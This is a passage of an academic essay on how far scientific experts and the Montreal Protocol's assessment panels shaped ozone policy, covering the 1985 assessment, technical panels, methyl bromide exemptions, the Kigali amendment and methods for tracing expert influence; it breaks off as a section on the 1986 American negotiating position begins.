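Litfin and Haas disagree more clearly about where influence comes from. Haas gave great weight to official posts. India Environment Portal summarises Litfin's view as being that experts' persuasiveness depends on the strength of competing discourses, not on institutional position. Environmental groups provide some evidence for Litfin's view. They held no government posts but became more influential after Montreal, when they learned to define issues in terms of scientific assessments. The example of the EPA's staff fits both views, since they had both persuasive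 arguments and official positions.

The growth projections are better evidence for Litfin. The EPA's staff produced their first long forecasts for the Vienna conference, so the negotiations helped determine what they calculated. Haas's theory works most simply when experts hold their causal beliefs before they enter politics.

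## Did scientific agreement come before the treaty?

Governments concluded the Vienna Convention in March 1985, before reviewers met that July to check the draft chapters of the year's international scientific assessment. A NOAA chronology that lists scientific assessments beside steps in the treaty puts the two in the same row. This layout makes events appear to follow the simplest account of expert influence, which scholars of science policy call the linear model. In that model, scientists establish the facts, agree on them and tell governments, which then act. Grundmann finds the model in official histories of the Montreal Protocol, along with the assumptions that science drives policy and that scientists must speak through a single international report.

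### From six reports to one

The six reports that Robert Watson set out to replace in the early 1980s came from the European Community, NASA, the US National Academy of Sciences, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the British government. They differed partly because their sponsors produced them in different ways. The American and British reports were long national studies, while UNEP's committee and the European Commission relied on small groups that wrote a summary in a one-week meeting. The WMO had already published a large international report in 1982, with more than 100 contributors, so Watson was not the first to use that format. The reports also differed because they came out in different years, and revised reaction rates kept changing the forecasts.

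The six were not entirely separate, either. Because nothing dramatic had changed, NASA staff wrote one of the agency's assessments without the usual large workshop and drew on UNEP's latest report instead.

Work on the new assessment began in autumn 1984. *Introduction and Science Summary*, its opening chapter, lists seven sponsors: NASA, NOAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from eleven countries contributed. They held more than thirty working meetings, spent a week reviewing the drafts at Les Diablerets in Switzerland, and then sent the chapters to the printers at the end of 1985. Watson, Mario Molina, Richard Stolarski and Steve Wofsy are among the scientists named at the head of the summary, and all four are also on Haas's list of the epistemic community, so the community helped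 to write the consensus that it later took to governments.

### What the 1985 assessment concluded

The scientists gave no single forecast. Their main results for total ozone depended on how fast emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would grow.

| CFC emissions | Other gases | Predicted loss of total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the 1980 rate | No change assumed | 5–9% in the long run |
| Growing by up to 1.5% a year | Growing at current rates | Less than 3% after 70 years |
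| Growing by 3% a year | Growing at current rates | 10% after 70 years, and rising rapidly |

The second forecast is milder than the first because it stops after seventy years, and because methane and carbon dioxide increase ozone in the models, offsetting some of the damage from chlorine. Newer models that included latitude predicted losses from constant emissions ranging from about 4 per cent in the tropics to 14 per cent near the poles.

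The uncertainty was large. One calculation put the eventual ozone loss from constant emissions at 5.7 per cent, give or take 5.4. The scientists said confidence in the predictions was limited because the models also produced much less ozone above 35 kilometres than instruments measured. They found little support for any trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983, and described the fall in ozone over Antarctica as "presently the subject of further analysis".

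They had thus agreed on a risk that depended on future emissions, but not that CFCs had already done measurable harm worldwide. Other bodies soon adopted the same findings. NASA's January 1986 report, *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere*, drew mainly on the international assessment. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986), which negotiators received when talks on the Protocol opened that December, gave the same forecasts for growing emissions. It also reported that production of the two main CFCs had risen by more than 7 per cent in 1984, much faster than in either scenario. Governments therefore began negotiating with a common forecast, though they could still disagree about which growth rate to believe.

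### Comparing the models in 1987

At the second negotiating session, in February 1987, the American delegation circulated an EPA analysis of how different controls would affect ozone. The analysis came from one simplified model, and the other delegations could not tell how reliable it was. UNEP convened the Würzburg meeting in April to find out. Seven experts attended, four of them American, and Peter Usher of UNEP chaired. The EPA supplied the scenarios for future emissions.

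The modellers prepared nine scenarios and compared five models on four of them. According to UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), the models' predictions of ozone loss up to 2050 agreed within a factor of two. Their predictions of chlorine increases differed by less than 10 per cent, which helps explain why negotiators later found it easier to agree on chlorine as a measure.

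The forecast of less than 2 per cent ozone loss by 2050 applied only to a true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs and halons. When the modellers tested a freeze on just CFC-11 and CFC-12, with 80 per cent compliance in developed countries and room for growth in developing ones, they predicted a loss of between 6.1 and 10.2 per cent. The comparison gave negotiators strong reasons to cover more chemicals and bring in more countries, but a weaker reason to choose any particular percentage cut.

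It also supplied some of the treaty's technical detail. The experts calculated how much ozone a kilogram of each chemical would destroy compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Two models gave 0.78 and 0.84 for CFC-113, and the Protocol later used 0.8.

The experts warned against reading too much into their agreement. Their models treated chemistry and radiation in similar ways, so a mistake in the shared assumptions could make them all wrong. Nobody had adequately checked any of the models against the real atmosphere. The choice of scenario created more uncertainty than the choice of model, and the experts asked for some simpler scenarios than the EPA's. In an addendum two weeks later, UNEP reported that future ozone loss depended strongly on the share of current emissions that came from developing countries. The extra scenarios assumed a share of either 10 or 25 per cent, a range that better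 trade statistics, but not better chemistry, could have narrowed.

The science did not show that governments had to halve their use of CFCs. In late February 1987 Winfried Lang, who chaired the talks, said that a cut of no more than 10 to 20 per cent was feasible over the next decade, according to Grundmann. Less than seven months later, governments agreed to cut 50 per cent. In between, modellers had made the forecasts easier to trust, but not alarming enough to explain the change.

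### Results that came too late

Scientists were also trying to find out why ozone was disappearing over Antarctica. Some blamed chlorine, and others thought unusual air movements were carrying the ozone away. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory linked the loss to chlorine using infrared measurements taken from the ground during a 1986 expedition (*Chlorine linked to annual depletion of atmospheric ozone*, 1987).

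A much larger expedition followed in August 1987. The journalist Pamela Zurer reported that 160 scientists, engineers and technicians had taken nearly every hotel room in Punta Arenas, Chile, the base for two NASA aircraft that would fly into the stratosphere over Antarctica. The Chemical Manufacturers Association helped sponsor the research. The aircraft made 25 flights in August and September. They were due to stay in Chile until the end of September, two weeks after governments signed the Protocol on the 16th.

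The most persuasive evidence came from James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard, who measured very large amounts of chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. The scientists called their first findings preliminary and described them in NASA's *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989) as their own views, not necessarily those of the sponsoring organisations. They did not present the full results until a meeting in Snowmass, Colorado, in May 1988. Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* reported that the data left no doubt about the role of man-made CFCs.

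The chemistry magazine C&EN reported in 1988 that the 1986 expedition had already collected all the key data, but that many sceptics changed their minds only after the aircraft flights. Even if the evidence against CFCs existed before Montreal, it does not follow that the negotiators had a scientific consensus to act on.

Scientists also reached agreement on a worldwide loss only after the treaty was signed. In October 1986 NASA and its partners formed the Ozone Trends Panel, in which more than 100 scientists re-examined ground and satellite measurements to see whether they showed a real decline. The panel published its findings in March 1988, six months after the signing. According to Grundmann, its members agreed that ozone was declining globally but did not agree on the causes. Parson (2003) recounts in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* that scientists first resolved the two alarming claims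 of 1985, about Antarctica and about large losses worldwide, in the year after governments adopted the Protocol. Calls to eliminate CFCs then spread.

### Harm, cause and remedy

Whether scientists agreed before the treaty depends on the question they were answering.

| Question | Position in September 1987 | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Would continued growth in CFCs deplete ozone? | The main models agreed that it would, but not on how much | |
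| Had ozone fallen over Antarctica? | Yes: UNEP's committee had accepted a fall of about 40% | |
| Were CFCs responsible there? | Disputed, with an expedition under way | Full results in May 1988 |
| Had ozone fallen worldwide? | Earlier reviews had found no significant trend in total ozone | Trends Panel found a decline in March 1988 |
| How far should governments cut? | No agreed scientific answer | Governments chose 50% in 1987 and a phase-out in 1990 |

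These dates matter because each kind of agreement supports a different decision. A government that accepts the harm but not the cause has reason to fund research but little reason to close CFC plants. One that accepts the cause may still prefer a freeze to a ban. Scholars who treat "the science" as a single question can date the consensus to 1986 or to 1988 and reach opposite conclusions about its influence on the treaty.

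Scientists reached a consensus before the Montreal Protocol, but it was about a prediction. Benedick later described the dangers the treaty addressed as resting on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts". The consensus was also compatible with much weaker controls than the ones governments chose.

### Two accounts of what the assessments did

Parson argues that authoritative assessment mattered because it limited the claims that parties could credibly make. It could do this even if scientists did not agree on a remedy. After 1986, a European official who called the long-term risk imaginary would have contradicted an assessment that the European Commission had sponsored, as would a campaigner who announced that scientists had measured a worldwide loss of ozone.

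If Parson is right, negotiators and companies should have dropped particular claims soon after the assessment appeared, and opponents should have begun citing the same forecasts while arguing about something else. Some of the record fits this prediction. In June 1986 DuPont's staff used methods similar to the assessment's and concluded that production should stop growing. After Würzburg, negotiators argued mainly about dates, voting rules and the size of the cut.

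But the limits were loose, and British ministers were still calling the global implications unclear in October 1987. The White House budget office based one of its objections on the mismatch between modelled and measured ozone in the upper stratosphere, which the assessment had reported. An assessment that reports its uncertainties leaves respectable arguments for delay, and its authority may even strengthen them. The best test would compare what the same officials and companies said about the science shortly before and after publication.

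Grundmann argues that before the consensus reports there was "strictly speaking, no epistemic community", only a few advocacy scientists, who publicly combined scientific judgement with a demand for a particular policy. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina did so from the beginning, and Paul Crutzen joined them later. Grundmann attributes the main influence to the wider transnational network they belonged to. It alarmed the public and won public credibility, which he considers the scarcest resource in such a dispute. The discovery of the ozone hole made the scientists' earlier warnings look justified. On this account, officials used the assessments to justify controls for which the network had already created support. In an earlier article, *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, Grundmann (1998) rejected both a chemical company's search for profit and an expert consensus as adequate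 explanations.

If his account is right, politicians should have responded to public alarm before scientists agreed, and most strongly where the advocates were best known. American policy in the 1970s fits this well, because customers and then the government turned against CFC sprays while the model calculations were still in dispute. His account doesn't explain the early 1980s well, when American regulation stalled even though Rowland was still campaigning. It is also hard to reconcile with West Germany, where the government moved towards a phase-out in 1987 despite little press coverage of ozone.

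Grundmann's dates are also weaker evidence against Haas than they seem. The first consensus report appeared in 1986, before governments began negotiating the Protocol, so by Grundmann's test an epistemic community could have existed in time for Montreal. Haas also required shared beliefs only among the network's members, not across the whole field. The objection is stronger for the decade before 1986, when the scientists calling for controls had no consensus report to support them.

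Grundmann mainly compares ozone with climate change. In *Ozone and climate* (Grundmann, 2006), he argues that governments adopted ambitious ozone rules under scientific uncertainty, but made much more modest climate commitments despite a large consensus. In these cases, agreement among scientists was therefore neither necessary for strong policy nor enough to produce it. In 2002 he had gone further and suggested that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, had weakened the case for action because its members kept to the agreed position and left the public argument to sceptics.

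Grundmann's later work makes that suggestion harder to support. In 2018 he called ozone depletion a "tame" problem, with a clear technical solution and a recognisable end point, and climate change a "wicked" one, with neither. He also stressed that only a few companies made CFCs, whereas nearly every part of the economy emits greenhouse gases. If the problems differ that much, governments might have done less about climate change than about ozone no matter how boldly climate scientists campaigned. The comparison is still evidence against the linear model, but it cannot show that advocacy produced an agreement in Montreal that scientific assessment could not have produced.

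## What influence did expert panels have once the treaty was in force?

Adler and Haas expected experts to keep their influence by helping to create institutions. The Montreal Protocol is a test of this claim because it gave experts a permanent role in revising the treaty. If the claim is right, governments should have kept following expert advice after the alarm of the late 1980s faded, even when the advice was costly to a powerful country.

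### How the panels work

Article 6 of the Protocol required the parties to convene panels of qualified experts at least a year before each review of the controls. The panels then had a year to report through the treaty's secretariat. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), this arrangement separated the assessment of evidence from political decisions. In May 1989 the parties endorsed four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. After 1990 the last two merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

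| Panel | Who does the work | Who reviews it | People involved in the 1998 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | Researchers, whom four co-chairs select with advice from a steering group | Outside reviewers by post, then a week-long meeting that agrees the conclusions | 304, from 35 countries |
| Environmental effects | 25 members, mainly from universities and research institutes | The members themselves, then outside scientists | 102, from 31 countries |
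| Technology and economics | 23 members, and standing committees from industry, government and universities | Other technical specialists for most committee reports; the panel itself for its summary | 230, from 46 countries |

Some of the people who had prepared the case for the treaty moved into the panels. John Hoffman, who had edited the EPA's risk assessment, co-chaired the first economic panel with Stephen Andersen, also of the EPA, and George Strongylis of the European Community, according to a July 1989 record of the Ozone Secretariat. A decade later Robert Watson was on the ten-member editorial team for UNEP's synthesis. The panels gave them a formal route to every government in the treaty, regardless of who was in office in Washington.

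According to the synthesis, between 1990 and 1992 the panels' scientists reported ozone losses outside the tropics in spring and summer as well as winter, and TEAP identified substitutes that would allow a near-complete phase-out of CFCs by 1995–97. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the phase-out in industrialised countries forward from 2000 to 1996. This sequence is consistent with expert influence, but UNEP notes that many multinational companies were giving up the chemicals much faster than the treaty required, so governments may partly have been catching up with industry.

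### Engineers from companies that used CFCs

In 1979 the RAND Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences each estimated how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs at any price. RAND put the maximum at 25 per cent and the Academy at 50 per cent. According to Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), supporters of deeper cuts could not rebut such figures because they lacked companies' technical knowledge.

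The organisers of the technology panel recruited mostly from companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals. Because negotiators distrusted CFC producers, the organisers excluded them until 1990. Separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams, aerosols and other uses assessed what could replace the chemicals in each.

Companies agreed to lend their engineers because governments had already decided to halve CFC use and seemed likely to go further. American companies were especially worried because the United States had already given up CFCs in spray cans, the one large use that was easy to replace. The working groups had protection from antitrust law, so engineers from competing firms could pool more expertise than even the largest firm had. They also learned which substitutes were likely to sell.

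Engineers who understood fire protection worked out how to phase out halons. The halon committee at first could not agree on a full phase-out, because no substitute worked as well in every fire extinguisher. But users were discharging much of the gas in training and equipment tests, and only a small fraction on fires that mattered. By avoiding unnecessary discharges and managing existing stocks, industrialised countries ended production in 1993, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, concludes that efficiency, not science, drove this success. Atmospheric scientists had nonetheless supplied the reason to end production.

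TEAP repeatedly told governments that they could cut further and faster than they had thought, and Parson judges that its estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Each finding made a tighter deadline easier to defend, and that prospect gave companies more reason to take part. Members also shared what they had learned with their industries and urged others to follow. Unlike a panel of atmospheric scientists, a technical panel can in this way change what it is assessing, because its members' work can change the cost of cuts.

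The phase-out was faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected, according to evaluations cited in GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. It is uncertain how much of the saving was due to TEAP. Companies facing a legal deadline would have looked for substitutes anyway, and patents on substitutes were already increasing after 1987.

In *Ozone Connections*, Canan and Reichman (2002) studied the panel through fieldwork, interviews, surveys and an analysis of the ties among its members. They argued that these ties were decisive. Members met in person several times a year, came to trust one another, and learned whose knowledge complemented their own. K. M. Sarma, a former head of the treaty's secretariat, said the network had more than 500 experts.

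Their study is limited because it examines a panel that had succeeded, and members may have become close partly because the work was going well. A reviewer of the book also pointed out that industry representatives dominated the process, and that people have blamed corporate influence for the failure of many other environmental negotiations. The reviewer asked how the public could be sure that appointed experts were acting in its interest.

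### How these experts differed from Haas's

The atmospheric scientists in Haas's account shared a belief about chlorine and a wish to restrict CFCs before governments had agreed to do so. Most of TEAP's engineers joined after governments had decided on controls, sent by employers who needed help complying. An engineer who doubted the ozone forecasts could still give sound advice on whether a new solvent cleaned circuit boards.

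Parson explains that the organisers wanted members whose expertise overlapped but whose commercial interests diverged. The supporter of one refrigerant would then face questions from the supporter of another, and producers of substitutes, who wanted a quick transition, would face customers who had to pay for it. TEAP's advice was credible partly because its members had reasons to catch one another's exaggerations, whereas Haas expected a community to be influential because its members agreed on values and aims.

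Many members became committed to protecting the ozone layer as the work went on, and Canan and Reichman describe them as becoming a community. But in Haas's theory, a community forms around shared beliefs before it gains a place in institutions, whereas here the treaty created the panels before any shared commitment developed. The technical panels are therefore good evidence that institutions can make expertise useful, but weaker evidence that an existing epistemic community continued to influence policy.

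### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a fumigant that growers put into the soil to kill pests and fungi before planting strawberries and tomatoes. It also releases bromine, which destroys ozone. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total. A 1995 UNEP report, which Gareau cites, estimated that ending its use by 2001 would reduce the excess chlorine in the atmosphere over time by 13 per cent, counting bromine as its equivalent in chlorine. No other measure available to governments would have reduced it as much.

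At first the United States wanted strict controls on methyl bromide. Its Clean Air Act required a domestic phase-out, and in 1992 it proposed that all industrialised countries phase out the chemical by 2000. France and Israel, which had large producers, opposed international restrictions. In 1997 the parties agreed to a phase-out by 2005 in industrialised countries and by 2015 in developing ones.

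TEAP's methyl bromide committee had much the same structure as its other committees, but its members had different incentives. It included methyl bromide producers from the start, and they had no plans to sell alternatives. In 1995 most members thought production could be halved by 2001, while a minority thought either that it could be eliminated or that it could fall by only a few per cent. This early division fits Haas's argument that experts lose influence when they lose their consensus. However, the members disagreed partly because some represented companies that would lose sales. By 1998 the committee was reporting alternatives for 95 per cent of uses and said that no crop needed the chemical.

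Growers could still ask for exemptions, on easier terms than users of CFCs had faced.

| | CFCs: "essential use" | Methyl bromide: "critical use" |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an exemption | Health, safety or the functioning of society | Avoiding "a significant market disruption" |
| Test for alternatives | None that is technically and economically feasible | None that is feasible for that user, crop and set of circumstances |
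| Typical uses | Asthma inhalers, some laboratory work | Strawberries, tomatoes |

The government requesting the exemption decided whether there would be a market disruption. The rule's wording also affected which research counted. Economists who considered society's overall welfare found that phasing out methyl bromide on strawberries and tomatoes was efficient. Economists at the University of California, Davis, funded by the California Strawberry Commission, found that some growers would lose income and that competing regions would gain market share. Both findings could be true, but the rule made the growers' losses the relevant ones.

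*Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (Gareau, 2008) describes the response to the requests. Gareau attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2006, recorded the debates and interviewed delegates. In July 2003 the committee declined to recommend any of the nearly 2,500 tonnes that the United States wanted for strawberry fields. It had evidence from 232 projects in developing countries that effective alternatives existed for every crop and situation tested except ginseng root rot and fresh dates. The American delegation replied that soils and climates varied, and that local rules in California limited the use of some alternatives.

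That November an American delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau treats this as a threat to leave the treaty, though the words he quotes do not quite amount to one.

At a special meeting in 2004, the president of the California Strawberry Commission told delegates that its 600 growers needed more time. The United States asked the committee to respond, and committee co-chair Jonathan Banks said that an industry could not change in a single season and recommended that governments grant the request. A European delegate complained that the process had become "some kind of auction system". The parties allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005.

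California's strawberries brought in $1.2 billion in 2004, or about $2 million for each of the 600 growers. Each grower had a strong reason to lobby, while the benefits of a thicker ozone layer would be spread across the world. Concentrated interests alone do not explain the outcome, though, because only a handful of companies made CFCs, and they eventually accepted a phase-out. Those companies could sell substitutes and most of their customers had little hope of an exemption, whereas the makers of methyl bromide had nothing else to sell and American growers had good reason to expect an exemption. According to Parson, technical panels did poor work whenever participants believed they could block further controls.

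Gareau blames market-based thinking that had taken hold in the treaty. He notes that delegates ignored Vanessa Bogenholm, a Californian strawberry grower who said farmers' finances should not outweigh the environment. They paid more attention when the NRDC revealed that American companies held large stockpiles of methyl bromide, at least 5,700 tonnes by one count. His evidence fits an explanation based on power at least as well. Other governments had reason to fear losing the United States, and Gareau himself says this fear contributed to the size of the exemption. A poorer country with the same soil problems could not have made the same threat.

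The committee kept its formal role throughout, but that role did not oblige governments to follow its advice or protect its members from pressure to change that advice. Adler and Haas's claim therefore holds for the experts' access to governments but only partly for their influence.

The setback was also limited. American exemptions for methyl bromide had fallen to just over 5,000 tonnes by 2007, about a fifth of the country's total use in 1991, although by 2009 they made up more than 90 per cent of those granted worldwide. In *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, Canan, Andersen and colleagues, including Gareau (2015), call methyl bromide one of a minority of cases that slowed the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals and were eventually corrected.

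### The panels since Kigali

The panels' work has since extended to climate change. In the early 1990s TEAP had counted the use of an HFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners as technical progress. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The panels later worked with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on a special report about them, and in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

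The scientific panel's tenth assessment, in 2022, estimated that the Kigali amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), it also found that factories were emitting more of the HFCs, HCFCs and CFCs they use as feedstocks (raw materials for other products) than expected. The Protocol exempts feedstocks from its production limits on the assumption that little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research indicating that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade. As with methyl bromide, the experts have identified a problem with a use that governments exempted, and chemical manufacturers have an interest in keeping the exemption.

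The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, and NOAA, NASA and the European Commission are again among its sponsors. Later assessments may have less evidence. In September the World Meteorological Organization warned that the global monitoring network was shrinking and that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Although the treaty requires governments to consult the panels every four years, the panels still depend on governments to pay for the measurements.

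## How can anyone show that experts changed a policy?

The dispute over methyl bromide made expert influence fairly easy to judge, because the committee's recommendation differed from what the American government wanted. More often a government does roughly what experts advised, and scholars have to work out whether the advice was the reason. Haas called the techniques for doing so "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members, establishes their causal and principled beliefs, traces what they did, and shows that they influenced decision makers at particular times. The researcher then looks for credible alternatives that the community's influence ruled out, and tests other explanations for what the decision makers did.

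Haas also suggested looking for the community's members, whose names may recur on lists of delegates or among the people who draft background reports and brief diplomats. Their early publications, speeches, legislative testimony and interviews should reveal their beliefs. A strong study would compare countries and also cover the years before and after the community was active, to show when its influence began and whether it lasted.

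To find the alternatives that experts ruled out, researchers have to ask what would have happened without those experts. Dunlop considers such counterfactual reasoning valuable but underused. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* quotes an example from a 1995 interview with James Lovelock, an early opponent of CFC controls. Lovelock thought that the public and politicians would probably never have taken the problem seriously if Sherwood Rowland had not been "so missionary about this". Lovelock had disapproved of Rowland's campaigning, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect. But he was describing public lectures rather than advice to officials, so his testimony is better evidence for the influence of an advocacy scientist than for Haas's theory.

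### Who counts as a member

Scholars who list an epistemic community's members after a treaty succeeds may include whoever helped bring it about. UCLouvain attributes to Haas a list of fourteen members of the ozone community. Five were officials, including Richard Benedick, who negotiated the treaty for the United States. If Benedick was a member, the claim that the community influenced the American delegation is partly true by definition.

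Haas proposed a stricter test for disciplines that rely on models. Researchers would belong to the same community if their models used the same key variables and equations. The leading ozone modellers would qualify, but the diplomats would not. DuPont's Mack McFarland, who in 1986 recommended only a limit on production, might also qualify. Shared equations are evidence of shared causal beliefs, but scholars would need other evidence that the researchers wanted the same policy.

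Expert influence is harder to show in the case of Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA. Bernstein's doctoral thesis, *The Compromise of Liberal Environmentalism* (1997), describes him as a career official trained in psychology. Thomas recalled disagreeing with William Graham, the White House science adviser, who wanted more research where Thomas wanted caution. "We just looked at the same thing and came to two different conclusions," Thomas said. They differed over risk rather than chemistry. Haas could reply that caution was one of the community's principled beliefs, but he would have to show that Thomas had taken it from the scientists.

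Cross offers the best defence of including officials, arguing that experts inside government can form an epistemic community and may have easier access to decisions there. She quotes Drake and Nicolaïdis's view that "the issue is not where community members sit but instead what they say". To tell a community from an ordinary committee, she would ask whether the members already knew one another, shared training, met informally and did more than their jobs required.

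A scholar can answer these questions without knowing who won. For ozone, the scholar could compile a list of people using only evidence from before 1986, and then examine what they achieved.

Cross also extends the theory to diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers, because she thinks professionalism holds a community together more than science does. That makes the boundary problem worse, because almost every negotiation involves skilled professionals and a scholar could usually find a community on the winning side.

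### Cases that ended in agreement

Haas's best-known studies, of the Mediterranean and of ozone, both concern successful cooperation. Dunlop points out that such cases are extreme examples because they show the most that experts can achieve. Cross complains that most later researchers also studied single cases. A scholar who looks only at successful treaties cannot tell how often equally united experts failed.

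Dunlop proposes studying what decision makers learn as well as whether they reach an agreement. She separates knowledge about means from the choice of goals. The atmospheric scientists of the 1970s tried to persuade governments to adopt cutting CFCs as a goal. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had already decided to make those cuts, so the engineers on its technology panel mostly taught governments about the means. This distinction lets scholars recognise influence that does not produce a treaty. However, learning is harder to observe than a signed agreement, and Dunlop accepts that researchers still have to connect what individual officials learned with what the government did.

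Researchers can also study cases where experts failed to change policy. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, discusses health technology assessment, which evaluates the medical, economic and ethical effects of treatments to help governments decide which ones to pay for. An international community of specialists wanted governments to adopt it. Löblová expects such a community to spread its arguments, gain access to decision makers and then convince them.

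In Poland, specialists in health technology assessment ran workshops for health officials, and some gained influence in the health ministry. They then convinced the minister that assessment would help Poland comply with a European directive and define a basic package of health services. Specialists in the Czech Republic pursued the same goal, but their country still had no assessment system when Löblová wrote. At European level, advocates had worked for years through networks with insecure funding before the European Commission proposed a regulation in 2018.

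Löblová considers several reasons why experts fail:

- They may not have convinced the people with power to act.
- Rival experts or interest groups may have defeated them.
- The issue may have been too political, or the community too divided.
- Officials may have had no urgent problem for which they wanted advice.

Comparing a success with a failure is more informative than studying a success alone. But experts can fail for so many reasons that a scholar could explain away any failure. The comparison tests the theory only if the scholar says beforehand which conditions experts need to change a policy. In the Polish case, the minister had urgent problems to solve, which suggests that officials' demand for advice may also explain as much as the experts' efforts.

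### Experts whom governments choose

Governments may select groups of experts who will support what they already want. Dunlop calls these groups "governmental" communities, to distinguish them from those that form independently among researchers. For example, European leaders who wanted economic and monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to supply the technical knowledge for it. Dunlop also found that the European Union and the United States justified different policies on hormones in livestock using different groups of experts, who had interpreted the same evidence differently.

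If each government can find experts who support its position, expert advice will match policy without having caused it. Bernstein adds that when two expert communities compete, their authority as experts cannot explain why a government followed one and not the other. Litfin's objection that power affects which interpretations prevail is strongest in such cases.

Dunlop describes five ways officials may come to follow experts. They may revise their beliefs in response to new information, or take on the experts' values. They may use expertise to gain a political advantage or to make a decision look legitimate. If the experts are well established, officials may follow them out of habit. A public record of agreement between a government and its advisers is consistent with all five.

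The relationship between officials and their experts can also change. In Dunlop's study of growth hormones, European Commission officials first used their experts for strategic reasons and later came to share more of their outlook. Cross likewise argues that a government-convened committee can develop its own views. The most useful evidence is therefore advice that a government did not want when it chose the advisers. Britain's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group gave such advice in July 1988, when it recommended an 85 per cent cut in CFCs that ministers had not yet accepted.

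### Agreement that follows policy

Experts may also agree because governments have already adopted a policy and paid for research to support it. Bernstein examined this possibility in a study of international environmental norms between the United Nations conferences at Stockholm in 1972 and Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Over those twenty years governments came to treat economic growth and open markets as compatible with protecting the environment, a combination that he calls liberal environmentalism. Haas had argued that a community committed to "scientific ecology", which treats environmental, social and economic problems as parts of one system, had shaped environmental policy. Bernstein would accept that explanation only if the answer to each of five questions was yes:

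- Did governments need agreed knowledge about cause and effect before they acted?
- Did this knowledge come from an identifiable group with particular values?
- Was the group independent of governments at first, and did it recruit its own members?
- Did it push governments towards policies they might not otherwise have adopted?
- Had the researcher ruled out other influences?

Bernstein rejected the explanation. His strongest example is the Brundtland Commission, whose 1987 report made "sustainable development" a common aim. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, in Austria, had been running a programme on nearly the same subject since 1982. The programme brought together natural and social scientists from East and West, so it closely resembled the community Haas had described. Yet the commission spent only one day consulting it. William Clark, the ecologist who led the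 programme, told Bernstein that the two groups had been practically invisible to each other. Clark thought the commission's work had later brought scientists and UN officials closer together. In this case, influence ran mainly from the politicians to the scientists.

Bernstein found something similar at the Stockholm conference. Governments had recruited national scientists to prepare for it, and one Canadian scientist remembered colleagues petitioning for a ten-year break from such meetings.

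In the ozone case, too, public attention and research money came before scientific agreement. After the press and television reported Rowland and Molina's warning in 1974, Congress received more letters about it than about any issue since the start of the Vietnam War. The government then funded larger research programmes, and scientists reached a firmer consensus much later. As an exception to his general conclusion, Bernstein accepts that atmospheric scientists acted as an epistemic community when they promoted precaution. But precaution is a judgement about how to act under uncertainty that nobody can derive from ozone chemistry.

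Bernstein's study is strong evidence against the claim that ecologists shaped environmental policy as a whole, but weaker evidence against Haas's account of the ozone treaty. Bernstein says it would be unfair to expect the theory to explain two decades of norms as well as it explains one agreement.

Dates are the best answer to the suspicion that policy shaped what experts believed, rather than the reverse. Rowland and Molina published their theory before any government had a policy on CFCs, so policy cannot have produced it. Policy may well have produced later parts of the case for controls, such as the EPA's long-term projections.

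### Persuasion or bargaining

As Sebenius's analysis implies, a treaty's text does not show whether a government changed its mind about a danger or gave in to pressure. Haas's comparison over time partly solves this problem. A government that changed its mind should keep its new position when the pressure stops, while one that gave in should try to recover what it lost. The European Community passed this test in 1990, when it wanted a faster phase-out than the United States did. But by then it also had stronger evidence and better prospects for substitutes, so even this case does not separate the effect of persuasion from other causes.

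Unusual behaviour behind the scenes can be more revealing. Cross reports that when senior European Union military officials have firm instructions from their governments that conflict with a consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out. Officials who were only bargaining for their governments would have attended and argued for their governments' position.

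A related problem is dividing the credit between experts and campaigners. David Toke argued in 1999 that Haas gives experts too much influence and interest groups and social movements too little. He thought the theory reduced environmentalists to amplifying what scientists said, and blamed a positivist outlook in which science supplies the truth. Dunlop rejected the charge of positivism because Haas treats a consensus as a temporary agreement that later discoveries may overturn. But she conceded that the theory does not explain how experts interact with other groups.

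In the 1970s, whale experts were losing influence while environmentalists were gaining it, and Dunlop suggests that the experts may have deliberately allied with the environmentalists. If so, a whaling rule that satisfied both groups would not show which one had persuaded governments. American scientists and the NRDC likewise both wanted CFC controls, so a scholar can separate their influence only where they asked for different things or acted at different times.

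### The American position of November 1986

Process tracing tests a causal claim by following the sequence of evidence in a single case. The American negotiating position suits this method because the State Department set it out in dated papers in November 1986, shortly before its delegate proposed a freeze and cuts of up to 95 per cent. The table compares the predictions of three explanations.

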